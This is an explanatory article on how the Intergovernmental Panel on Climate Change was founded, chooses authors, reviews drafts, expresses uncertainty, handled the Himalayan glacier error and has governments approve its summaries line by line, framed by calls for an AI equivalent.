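# How the IPCC produces its assessments, and what proposals for an AI equivalent take from it

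## What the IPCC is and why governments set it up as their own body

In October 2023 the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called for "an AI equivalent of the IPCC". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is an organisation of governments that assesses published research on how the climate is changing, how that affects people and ecosystems, and what could limit it. Two UN agencies founded it in 1988: the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which links national weather services, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The IPCC does no research itself. Every five to seven years it issues a set of reports written by unpaid scientists and endorsed by governments, which then use them in the UN climate negotiations.

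The "I" in IPCC stands for "Intergovernmental", though people sometimes expand it as "International". *Origin and Design*, a chapter on the panel's beginnings by the political scientist Tora Skodvin, explains why the difference matters. An international assessment brings together scientists from many countries, while an intergovernmental one has states as its members. No large scientific assessment had worked that way before 1988, and the choice went against the belief, common then and now, that science and politics should be kept separate.

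### The experts who came first

The IPCC's predecessors were meetings of individual experts. In 1985 WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, brought experts from 29 countries to Villach in Austria. The news there was a calculation that methane and other minor gases could together warm the planet about as much as carbon dioxide, according to *International Cooperation* (2026), part of the American Institute of Physics (AIP) online history of global warming. Changes that scientists had expected in a century would therefore come twice as fast. The experts warned that the first half of the 21st century could bring a larger rise in global temperature than any in human history, and suggested that governments consider a treaty.

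UNEP's director, the Egyptian biologist Mostafa Tolba, already wanted a climate convention like the one countries had just signed on the ozone layer. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, by Shardul Agrawala (1997), is the fullest account of what followed. Agrawala had worked for one of the IPCC's working groups in 1994–95 and interviewed several of the founders. In July 1986 the three sponsors of the Villach meeting created an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, to which each nominated two experts. The six members had excellent credentials, but the group had no budget and no defined list of questions, and it did not have to report to governments or even to its sponsors' governing bodies. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist in the group who later became the IPCC's first chair, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". One observer likened the six to private consultants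 for the heads of the three organisations.

The Rockefeller Brothers Fund paid for two workshops in 1987 under the group's name. Participants proposed limiting global warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala criticises this proposal because the science behind a single global threshold was weak, and because deciding how much warming is tolerable is a value judgement that scientists have no special standing to make. A larger conference in Toronto in June 1988 asked governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Governments did not act on this target, and AIP notes that by 2005 emissions had risen to more than a third above the 1988 level.

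### Why governments wanted the assessment in their own hands

Tolba had also written to the US Secretary of State, urging action, and during 1986 a board of US government agencies discussed the letter but disagreed about it. The Department of Energy refused to treat the Villach report as grounds for a treaty because it was "not prepared by government officials". Agrawala suspects rivalry, since the department had its own climate assessment under way and had tried, with little success, to promote it at Villach. The White House held that the evidence was inconclusive and that acting on it would be expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a convention but first wanted governments involved in settling the disputed science.

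The compromise was to recommend an "intergovernmental mechanism" for assessing the science. This involved government officials in the assessment, as the Department of Energy had asked, and gave the White House more time. It also made an eventual treaty more likely by involving other governments, which suited the other two agencies. The US government also wanted to keep Tolba from directing work on climate the way he had directed work on ozone, so it favoured joint sponsorship by WMO and UNEP.

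WMO's Executive Council, under strong American influence, passed the resolution needed to create the IPCC in June 1987, a year before the Toronto conference and the hot American summer that are often credited with producing it. WMO invited governments to join in March 1988, and their delegates first met that November. In December the UN General Assembly, acting on a proposal from Malta, gave the new panel its mandate. The panel was to assess the magnitude, timing and potential effects of climate change, along with "realistic response strategies", a phrase from the resolution quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute over the next reports.

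Historians agree that the United States shaped the design but differ over its motives. Skodvin thinks a likely motive was to control any discussion of what governments should do to limit climate change. No other political forum for that discussion existed in 1988. The United States took the chair of the working group on responses and reportedly used it to argue that American domestic efforts were working and that nothing further was urgent. AIP makes the stronger claim that the Reagan administration was the panel's principal architect, that the administration's conservatives feared the pronouncements of independent scientists more than those of an official body, and that the rule requiring every government's consent was meant to be "a recipe for paralysis".

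That last claim probably goes too far. On Agrawala's evidence, the American position was a bargain, and two of the parties to it wanted a treaty. Agrawala also concedes that much of the drafting in 1987 remains obscure, so any claim about the founders' intentions should be cautious. The formal rules came later in any case. The first session did not discuss peer review, and governments approved the first summaries in 1990 but wrote line-by-line approval into the rules only in 1993.

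Bolin gave a sceptical colleague a less cynical reason for including governments. Many countries, he said, and developing countries above all, "simply don't trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated". The Advisory Group could not have met that objection, however good its members were. Agrawala offers a guess about why political sponsors ended up with a scientifically respectable body. So many actors with clashing interests helped found it that none could control it, and all could accept an independent scientist of Bolin's standing as chair. His presence then made it easier to recruit other good scientists.

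Making the IPCC an intergovernmental body had drawbacks. Many people regard its summaries as politically negotiated texts, and Agrawala writes that this has at times damaged their credibility. The IPCC has defended itself by making its rules increasingly detailed, which Skodvin says has made the process increasingly complicated and slow.

### Members, plenary, Bureau and authors

Any member state of the United Nations or WMO can take part in the IPCC. Delegates of the member governments meet in plenary, usually twice a year. The plenary (called "the Panel" in the rulebook) decides which reports to produce, sets the budget and endorses the finished work. It decides by consensus, so a few determined governments can delay a decision.

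In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC and 65 other organisations. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American exit points out that the IPCC, unlike a treaty, has no procedure for withdrawal, so a government leaves by no longer attending, nominating authors or paying. The United States had already stopped doing these things in March 2025, when it missed a plenary for the first time since the IPCC was founded. Fifty-five authors at American institutions are still working on the current reports because they could be nominated through other channels, but the US government has given up its say over the wording.

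The plenary elects a Bureau, the group of scientists who lead an assessment. Below it are three working groups, each with its own Bureau:

- Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change.
- Working Group II covers its impacts and how societies can adapt.
- Working Group III covers mitigation, meaning ways to reduce emissions or remove greenhouse gases from the air.

Tolba proposed the division into three working groups in a speech to the first session. There had been some talk of five because Malta wanted to add legal questions. Governments had agreed beforehand that Britain would chair the group on science, the Soviet Union the one on impacts and the United States the one on responses. Since 1993 the rules have required each group to have two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. This was part of a long effort to widen participation. Only 14 countries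 from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, attended the first plenary in 1988, compared with 98 in 1995.

The IPCC's permanent staff is tiny for its reach. WMO hosts the secretariat, and governments host a technical support unit for each working group. In 1997, Agrawala counted fewer than eight professional staff across the secretariat and the working groups. The authors are volunteers. Their universities and institutes keep paying their salaries, their governments usually pay for travel, and an IPCC trust fund pays for scientists from developing countries. Agrawala sees this as an advantage because people without permanent posts have less reason to defend the way things are done. The arrangement also leaves the IPCC dependent on a few donors. Carbon Brief calculated that the United States had supplied about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history,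 some $67 million, but the country paid nothing in 2025.

### Relevant to policy and neutral about it

The IPCC's rules require reports to be relevant to policy and "neutral with respect to policy". A report can describe how much warming would follow from a given path of emissions, or what it would cost to change the path, but it does not recommend which path governments should take. Bolin also kept the panel from setting priorities for climate research, because he expected a fight as soon as its experts could influence where the funding went.

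The IPCC was not fully policy-neutral at the start. An American diplomat chaired the first Working Group III, which debated legal instruments and possible elements of a climate convention, so for two years the IPCC both assessed the science and helped prepare a treaty. Brazil and Mexico, among others, distrusted a process in which few developing countries had taken part, and they pressed for the UN General Assembly to take charge. In 1990 the Assembly created a separate negotiating committee, which split the negotiations from the scientific assessment. Skodvin suggests that the old Working Group III had meanwhile drawn political argument away from the other two groups when they were most exposed to it. If so, the IPCC's policy neutrality depends a good deal on governments having somewhere else to negotiate.

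### The assessment cycle

The IPCC works in assessment cycles. In each cycle, the three working groups each produce a report, and a synthesis report then combines their findings. The IPCC also publishes special reports on narrower subjects during the cycle. The table lists the first six cycles, with dates from Carbon Brief. The last column shows the time from the start of each cycle to its synthesis report.

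| Cycle | Start | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III | Synthesis | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nov 1988 | Aug 1990 | Jun 1990 | Jun 1990 | Aug 1990 | 1 yr 9 mo |
| Second | Feb 1992 | Dec 1995 | Oct 1995 | Oct 1995 | Dec 1995 | 3 yr 10 mo |
| Third | Sep 1997 | Jan 2001 | Feb 2001 | Mar 2001 | Sep 2001 | 4 yr |
| Fourth | Apr 2002 | Feb 2007 | Apr 2007 | May 2007 | Nov 2007 | 5 yr 7 mo |
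| Fifth | Apr 2008 | Sep 2013 | Mar 2014 | Apr 2014 | Nov 2014 | 6 yr 7 mo |
| Sixth | Oct 2015 | Aug 2021 | Feb 2022 | Apr 2022 | Mar 2023 | 7 yr 5 mo |

Every assessment cycle has taken longer than the one before. The pandemic and an unusual number of extra reports help explain the length of the sixth, but the trend is much older. The seventh began in July 2023 and should end with a synthesis report in 2029, although governments have yet to agree when its working group reports will appear, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

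Complaints about the pace started early. In 1994 Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, then chair of the treaty negotiations, said that the IPCC suffered from a "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome". He said it had nourished the idea of a convention, but when the convention began to walk and ask for food, the IPCC replied that it had its own programme of work. The panel now had two quicker products. Special reports took one or two years. Technical papers took about six months and drew only on reports that governments had already approved, so they needed no new line-by-line approval.

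### The treaty record and the Nobel Prize

People look to the IPCC as a model mostly because of what happened after its reports came out. The first assessment appeared in 1990, and in 1992 governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which commits them to preventing dangerous human interference with the climate. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired those negotiations, told Agrawala that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. He gave less weight to the findings than to government officials' participation, which had taught them about the problem and made them readier to negotiate. Ripert was well placed to know, though he was not neutral, since he had chaired an IPCC committee himself.

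Later reports informed later agreements. In 1995 Working Group I concluded that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on climate", and the chief American negotiator used that line to argue for a binding treaty. The fifth assessment is partly credited for the 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of holding warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. Under the agreement, countries also review their collective progress every five years, and the sixth assessment was a main source for the first review, which ended in 2023. The IPCC also helped develop the methods countries use to count their greenhouse gas emissions, a more routine contribution that may have lasted best.

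None of this proves that the reports caused the treaties. Agrawala called the influence of the first two cycles "occasional, but significant", and found that they did far more to start and sustain political concern than to shape what governments then did. Kari De Pryck of the University of Geneva similarly told Carbon Brief that the five-yearly reviews remain a political process in which science is one input among several.

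In 2007 the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Al Gore, the former US vice-president. The Norwegian Nobel Committee honoured them for building up and spreading knowledge about man-made climate change, and for laying the foundations of the measures needed to counteract it. The prize recognised that knowledge and its public effect, not how the IPCC chose its authors or corrected its mistakes. Three years later, an outside review by the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, recommended changes to those procedures. According to its procedures page, the IPCC then revised its rules on which literature authors may use, the role of review editors and how reports should treat differing scientific views. In 2011 it adopted a protocol for handling errors and a conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders and authors, neither of which it had when it won the prize.

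## How a report is written: choosing authors, reviewing drafts and stating uncertainty

Governments put most of those changes into the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013), the rulebook for writing a report (Appendix A). They adopted it in 1999 and last amended it in 2013. Under these rules, a report starts with a scoping meeting and an outline, followed by a call for authors, two drafts that outsiders review, and a final draft.

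### Scoping and the outline

At the scoping meeting, experts draft an outline of the report. Governments, Bureau members and observer organisations (outside bodies that the plenary has admitted to its sessions) nominate people to attend, and the working group's Bureau picks the participants. After the meeting, the plenary decides whether to produce the report and, if so, agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget.

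Governments therefore settle what a report will cover before it has any authors, but they leave the authors some discretion. For the sixth assessment (AR6), the IPCC's *Chapter Outline of the Working Group I Contribution* (2017) fixed twelve chapters and listed topics under each, but the plenary asked authors to treat the topics as "indicative". The authors had to write a chapter on extreme weather, for example, but could decide how much of it to devote to tropical cyclones.

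### Choosing the authors

Governments nominate authors, but the working group's Bureau selects them. Each government submits names through its focal point, an office or official, and observer organisations and Bureau members can also make nominations. The rules allow the Bureau to add experts whom nobody nominated but whose publications it knows. It seems to use that power little, since IPCC (2025) describes all the current reports' authors as nominees. Observer organisations matter more in practice because they can nominate scientists whose own government will not, as the American authors on the current reports have found.

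The rules ask the Bureau to aim for four things in each team:

- a range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and expertise
- a spread of regions, with at least one author and normally two or more from developing countries
- a mixture of newcomers and people who have worked on IPCC reports before
- gender balance

Governments influence the choice of authors indirectly. They elect the Bureau, most recently in Nairobi in July 2023, and the Bureau has to report to them on how far it met these aims. But the rules do not give any government a veto over an individual author.

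For the seventh assessment (AR7), the Bureau chose 664 authors and review editors in 2025 from 3,771 nominees. The IPCC says they come from 111 countries, whereas Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, counts 90. The counts probably differ because one uses citizenship and the other uses place of work. Just over half of those chosen come from developing countries or economies in transition, up from 44 per cent in AR6, and the share of women rose from 33 to 46 per cent.

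The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2025) describes how Working Group I chose its authors. Its support staff sorted 1,019 nominations by expertise. Bureau members each proposed 15 people per chapter, then cut their lists to about nine. The co-chairs assembled draft teams from these lists, and the Bureau debated the teams by email before settling the last places at a two-day meeting in Geneva. It selected 193 people. Women were 32 per cent of the nominees but 43 per cent of those selected. The share of newcomers fell from 83 per cent of nominees to 61 per cent of those selected, and the share of people from Asia fell from 30 to 21 per cent. Changes this large show that the Bureau did more than ratify governments' lists.

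*Inside the IPCC* (2024), by O'Reilly, Vardy and two other social scientists, gives the fullest explanation of why the IPCC works to get a mix of authors. The four were the first researchers the IPCC allowed into its authors' meetings, and during AR6 they attended twelve of them and held more than 200 interviews. In their account, the IPCC deliberately brings in people with different biases, rather than looking for authors without any, and has them reach agreement by arguing. They also found that authors' experience of the process varied greatly with gender, seniority and whether they came from a rich or a poor country, so a balanced list of authors does not guarantee them an equal say.

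### Drafts and reviews

Lead authors write the chapters, and coordinating lead authors run each chapter team. They can enlist contributing authors, who supply a passage, a graph or some data. The work lasts about three years and includes four week-long meetings, according to a guide for applicants by the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies. It can become a full-time job near a deadline.

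Authors draw mainly on peer-reviewed research. They do not have to agree on everything, but the rules require them to record any minority view that has significant scientific support, along with the arguments for it.

Only experts review the first draft. They normally have eight weeks to comment, and at least six unless the plenary decides otherwise. Anyone who can show some relevant qualification may register as a reviewer. Governments receive this draft for information and comment on the second draft, which experts review again at the same time. This round lasts at least eight weeks, and each government's focal point has to combine the views of its ministries into one set of comments. The authors then prepare the final draft. Governments comment in writing once more, on the Summary for Policymakers alone, before they meet to approve it.

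Two to four review editors oversee each chapter. Normally one is a Bureau member and another is an independent expert, and none may write or review the material they oversee. They check that authors have given every substantive comment proper consideration, advise on contentious points, and report in writing to the governments at the end. They cannot rewrite a chapter, because the final text remains the lead authors' responsibility.

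The IPCC keeps drafts confidential until governments have accepted the report, then publishes them with all the comments and the authors' replies. Reviewers therefore know that anyone will be able to see if the authors dismissed a good objection. Outsiders can also use the record to work out how a mistake got into the report.

The AR7 reports have reached their first review. Experts commented on the Working Group I draft from 10 August to 2 October 2026, as IPCC (2026) had announced. The review for Working Group II, on impacts, closed on 4 December, and the review for Working Group III, on mitigation, runs until 2 February 2027, according to *Engage*, USAA-IPCC's page for American scientists who want to take part. Carbon Brief reports that the October plenary in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row at which governments failed to settle both the budget and the timeline.

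### One report in numbers

The Working Group I report of August 2021 illustrates the scale. The table shows the timetable that governments agreed along with its outline, and the number of comments each review produced.

| Stage | Dates in the 2017 plan | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary agrees the outline | 10 Sep 2017 | |
| Call for authors | 15 Sep – 27 Oct 2017 | |
| Selection of authors | 29 Jan – 4 Feb 2018 | |
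| Experts review the first draft | 29 Apr – 23 Jun 2019 | 23,462 |
| Experts and governments review the second draft | 2 Mar – 26 Apr 2020 | 51,387 |
| Final draft, with government comments on the summary | 7 Dec 2020 – 31 Jan 2021 | 3,158 |
| Governments meet to approve the summary | 12 – 18 Apr 2021 | |

The pandemic delayed the last stages, and the report came out on 9 August 2021, three years and eleven months after governments agreed the outline. The three review periods in the plan total only 24 weeks. Most of the time went on finding authors, writing, and answering comments, so shorter reviews would not have brought the report out much sooner.

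The IPCC's *Climate change widespread, rapid, and intensifying* (2021) credits 234 authors from 66 countries. Of these, 36 were review editors, and the other 198 wrote the report with help from 517 contributing authors. They cited more than 14,000 works. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* on the report's citations estimates that only 11 of these were not in English, although the authors may have read non-English work that they did not cite.

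The 78,007 comments, about 390 for each author, came from 1,891 experts and 47 governments, according to an IPCC diagram of the process. Only about a quarter of the 195 member governments commented. AR6 as a whole received 206,478 comments, and authors had to log what they did about each one, according to the Norwegian Environment Agency's call for reviewers, *Gi innspill til FNs klimapanel sin andre delrapport* (2026).

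### Confidence and likelihood

Readers of a report that draws on 14,000 studies need to know which findings are solid. IPCC authors indicate this with calibrated language, a fixed set of terms. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defined these terms for all three working groups.

Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement across the evidence and experts as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to choose a level of confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for this, so two teams could choose different levels for the same evidence and agreement, though more of either should raise confidence. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should give those two ratings without a confidence level.

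Authors use a likelihood term when they can estimate a probability from observations, models or expert judgement. Confidence levels are not probabilities, and the 2010 guidance removed the numbers that an earlier version had attached to them.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
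| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so "likely" in an IPCC report means a probability of at least about two in three, and could mean even 99 per cent. Authors may use "about as likely as not" only to state a probability, not to say that nobody knows.

A sentence on heatwaves in the 2021 summary uses both the likelihood and confidence scales. It begins with a likelihood term, calling it "virtually certain" that hot extremes have become "more frequent and more intense across most land regions since the 1950s". Thermometers have recorded the trend, so the authors could put the probability that it is real at 99 per cent or more. They did not need to add a confidence level, because under the guidance a likelihood term implies high or very high confidence unless they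 state otherwise.

The sentence then adds, after a clause about cold extremes, "with high confidence that human-induced climate change is the main driver". This is a judgement about cause, which depends on physical understanding and on comparing models with and without human emissions. The authors thought the evidence and agreement were strong but chose not to give a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean, say, 80 per cent. Dividing the sentence this way also follows the guidance, which asks authors to consider judging causes and effects separately.

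Authors may state a finding as plain fact, without such terms, when the evidence is overwhelming. The same summary opens by calling it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that groups of authors tend to converge on a view and then become too sure of it, so they suggested that each member write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. They asked authors to describe unlikely outcomes that would do great harm, since a summary of only the most probable results would leave out much of the risk.

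The rules for stating uncertainty are clearer than the practice. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of how authors used the terms in three special reports from 2018 and 2019, notes criticism that the fifth assessment applied them inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. Authors also increasingly rely on confidence, the scale without numbers. Relying on it may be honest where probabilities are hard to estimate, but it makes findings harder to compare and to prove wrong.

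### The Himalayan glacier error

The best-known failure of IPCC review concerns a sentence in the 2007 Working Group II report. The chapter on Asia stated that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. This was badly wrong, because many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and were melting far too slowly to vanish in three decades.

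The IPCC chapter had cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. WWF had taken the 2035 date from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*, which reported the views of an Indian glaciologist, Syed Hasnain. No peer-reviewed study supported the date. In a 2010 letter to the journal *Science*, the glaciologist Graham Cogley and three colleagues pointed to another likely source of confusion. A 1996 Russian paper had predicted that glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. The IPCC chapter gave the same two areas for the Himalayas alone, with the date 2035.

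Published review comments show that the Japanese government asked how certain the claim was. David Saltz, an Israeli ecologist, pointed out that the draft had the glaciers disappearing in one sentence and still covering 100,000 square kilometres in the next. The authors replied that they had made revisions or had missed the point, but the date stayed in. The error also survived partly because most of the IPCC's glacier specialists were working on the separate Working Group I report. The claim never reached the Summary for Policymakers, so governments did not review it line by line.

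In January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret and admitted that the chapter had not met its standards of evidence. Hackers had just published emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and opponents of climate policy used both episodes to attack the panel. That March, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review.

The review, published in August 2010, judged the assessment process successful overall. It found that authors had not adequately considered some of the comments on the glaciers, and concluded that stronger enforcement of existing procedures could minimise such errors. It also criticised Working Group II for expressing high confidence in statements with little evidence. The guidance on calibrated language addressed this criticism, and authors have since had to base every key finding on an explicit judgement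 of evidence and agreement, and explain that judgement in the chapter.

The reviewers wanted review editors to use their authority more. They proposed that editors pick out the most significant comments and that authors answer those in detail, with short replies to the rest and none to corrections of style. IPCC (2011) records that governments responded by endorsing new guidance for review editors and raising the maximum number per chapter to four because of the workload. They also added to the rules an open search for expert reviewers, a practice the working groups had already begun. They could not agree on whether to make expert reviews anonymous, so they left the choice to each working group.

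Other changes dealt with sources, mistakes and outside interests:

- **Literature.** Authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may still use reports from governments, companies and other organisations, but they must check the quality of each one. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources for scientific information, and blogs, social media and broadcasts are ruled out.
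- **Errors.** Anyone can report a suspected error to the secretariat. The working group's current leaders decide whether to pursue it and consult the chapter's authors. If the authors deny the error, a small review group examines the passage, and a committee of at least three outside experts can follow. The protocol covers only mistakes of fact that the authors could have avoided at the time, so nobody can use it to add newer research or reargue a judgement.
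- **Conflicts of interest.** Authors and Bureau members must declare interests from which they could gain. A strongly held scientific opinion does not count as a conflict. The IPCC checked every author appointed for AR7 under this policy.

These rules might not have stopped the glacier claim. The ban on magazines would have excluded the *New Scientist* article, but the chapter's authors cited WWF, whose reports are still allowed. The old rules already required authors to assess such sources critically, and this team had not done so. The error protocol would have produced a correction sooner once somebody complained. Catching the mistake before publication would still have depended on a review editor who read the comments closely and on authors willing to listen.

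## How governments approve the summary line by line

The Summary for Policymakers is the most widely read part of a report and the only part that governments approve line by line. The IPCC has three levels of endorsement, each for a different kind of text.

| Level | Text | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Summary for Policymakers | Discuss and agree every line, in consultation with the authors |
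| Adoption | Main text of a synthesis report | Discuss and agree it section by section |
| Acceptance | Chapters and Technical Summary of a working group or special report | Endorse the whole as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing the lines |

Governments approve only the Summary for Policymakers line by line, partly because the full report is too long to negotiate that way. In the 2021 Working Group I assessment, the summary has about 30 pages and the full report more than 2,000. The Technical Summary, a longer digest that authors write for specialists, does not go through line-by-line approval either.

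Governments approve the summary in a working group session. The plenary then accepts the whole report and can note substantial disagreements, but it cannot change the summary. Governments lose little under this rule, since all of them may take part in the working group's session.

### An approval session, step by step

The co-chairs choose a small team of authors, usually two from each chapter, to draft the summary. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, found that the United States, Germany and Britain supplied 34 per cent of these drafters across the fifth and sixth assessments. The drafters use governments' written comments to predict which lines governments will dispute, and check that each statement can be traced to the chapters. If they expect a government to reject a sentence, they may drop it or prepare to defend it. The revised draft may reach delegates only a day, or even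 an hour, before the session opens.

De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* gives the fullest description of what happens next. De Pryck observed IPCC plenaries between 2014 and 2022. A session usually lasts a week. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing a podium with the authors and Bureau members. The chair, normally one of the working group's co-chairs, opens a sentence or figure for discussion, and everyone can follow the proposed edits as tracked changes.

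If no delegate asks to speak, the sentence stands. Otherwise delegates propose changes, and the authors explain what the chapters support and suggest other wording. If a few countries still object, the chair sends them to a "huddle", an informal talk at the back of the room or in the corridor. A wider dispute goes to a contact group, which meets in its own room. Two government delegates chair it, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Contact groups can go on for days, and more of them form towards the end of the week. Any agreed wording goes back to the full session.

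Governments approve the summary without voting. The rules require them to make every effort to reach consensus and, if they fail, to explain their differing views and record them on request. A footnote could therefore record a lone objection, but in practice governments dislike being named in a summary and prefer to put their reservations in the minutes, or everyone agrees to delete the passage.

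The authors' main power is to refuse wording that the chapters do not support, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if governments overrode them. They have less power to prevent deletions, since a shorter summary can still be accurate, but they sometimes succeed. The philosopher John Broome, a lead author of the fifth assessment, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report. After the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

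After governments approve the summary, the authors may have to adjust the chapters to match it. Because a summary normally follows its report, this can look as though governments are editing the science. The IPCC allows only the changes needed for consistency and lists them in writing. This safeguard depends on the authors refusing unsound wording during the approval session, because any they accept would then alter the chapters too.

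### Berlin, April 2014

The hardest sessions are on the summaries from Working Group III, which has to discuss who emits greenhouse gases and what treaties have achieved. Governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the group's contribution to the fifth assessment, twenty months before they were due to finish a new climate agreement in Paris.

The draft summary grouped countries' emissions by the World Bank's four income classes. This clearly showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil, had grown so fast that by 2010 they almost equalled those of high-income countries. The 1992 climate convention instead lists the countries that were industrialised at the time and gives them heavier duties. Saudi Arabia and Singapore are not on that list, though both are rich. A chart by income could therefore support an argument for new obligations in Paris.

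Developing countries objected to the breakdown of emissions by income group, and the delegates removed it. Justin Gillis reported in the *New York Times* that rich countries, including the United States, struck out language that might have implied large payments to poorer countries. Both points remain in the full report. The Technical Summary has a chart of emissions by income group for 1970, 1990 and 2010, whereas the approved summary breaks emissions down only by sector, such as energy or transport.

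Governments cut more from the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had coordinated the chapter behind it, wrote to the co-chairs that governments had deleted almost three quarters of the section's text. By his account, delegates treated any text that conflicted with their negotiating positions as unacceptable, and one or two countries could get a sentence removed. The chapter had concluded that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 emissions treaty, had limited effects on global emissions, partly because some countries never ratified it and others missed their targets. The approved summary says only that the protocol "offers lessons" on matters such as participation and environmental effectiveness, without stating what the lessons are.

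Several authors complained that they had produced a summary *by* policymakers rather than one for them. David Victor, another coordinating author, and two colleagues argued in *Science* for better ways of grouping countries. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who also helped write the report, replied in the same issue that no way of grouping countries is politically neutral. Different countries appear most responsible depending on whether emissions are shown by income, per person or added up since 1850. Hughes likewise treats approval as the stage at which developing countries can contest an account written mostly by authors from the global north.

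This defence works fairly well for the income groups, since governments had a real disagreement about how to present the data, but badly for the Kyoto passage. Whether a treaty reduced emissions is an empirical question. The authors had answered it with appropriate caution, and governments removed the answer because it was awkward.

### Ownership and the American exit

The argument for accepting such losses is that governments find it hard to disown a text they have agreed line by line. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that approving the text gave governments "full ownership of its contents". Delegates to the climate negotiations generally expect nobody to reopen the findings there. Campaigners now also cite the approved summaries as evidence when they take governments to court, a use that governments probably did not intend.

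However, governments do not always support a report whose summary they have approved. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States, under the first Trump administration, had a statement added to the minutes that approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report. According to De Pryck, the four governments worried that others could use it to call for stronger action.

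The United States has since gone much further, announcing its exit in January 2026. But the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) still counted 195 member countries that March, the same number as before, so the United States was still on the list. After the COP31 climate talks in November 2026, President Trump falsely claimed that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science (Yandell, 2026, *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’*). He was most likely distorting an updated set of emissions scenarios that other scientists, not the UN group, had proposed.

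American delegates approved the sixth assessment's summaries under President Biden, but this did not restrain his successor. The sense of ownership that governments get from approving the text seems to influence those that want to keep their standing in the negotiations, but has little effect on one that is leaving them.

### Whether approval weakens the text

The Berlin session was one of several in which governments removed something important. When they approved the summary of the sixth assessment's synthesis report in March 2023, Finland wanted it to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. However, participants tend to remember and retell the worst fights, so these anecdotes cannot show what approval does to a typical sentence.

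In 2016, Katharine Mach and three colleagues compared IPCC summaries from recent assessment reports before and after government review and approval. They measured length and reading ease, and followed one summary through every stage of revision. The summaries grew by 17 to 53 per cent, except in politically sensitive cases where governments failed to agree and the text shrank, as it had in Berlin.

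Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* described the resulting summaries as longer but clearer. But by reading-ease scores, only some summaries became easier to read, although all were about as readable as other professionally edited assessments. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, co-written by a lead author of an IPCC health chapter, suggests that years of answering critical comments may lead authors to avoid clear statements. This suggestion rests on one author's experience, whereas Mach's team measured the texts.

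The most useful finding from the study, which followed one summary throughout, is that most revisions came before the approval session opened, as authors responded to written comments. These revisions mainly improved clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Changes made during the session had more to do with policy relevance, fuller lists of examples and shades of expert judgement. Much of the benefit of involving governments may therefore come from their written comments, which do not require line-by-line approval.

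The study has two weaknesses. One of its four researchers, Chris Field, had co-chaired Working Group II and called the approval process "a little jewel", so the team was partly judging its own work. Reading-ease scores and word counts also don't measure whether a missing sentence mattered, since a summary could grow by a third and still lose its most important finding.

*Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims across all six assessments. Some pairs compared a Summary for Policymakers with its Technical Summary, and others compared newspaper coverage from ten American and British outlets with the Summary for Policymakers. Claims in the Summaries for Policymakers were more severe than those in the Technical Summaries, the opposite of what we would expect if governments usually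 watered down the science. Newspapers shifted the claims further in the same direction.

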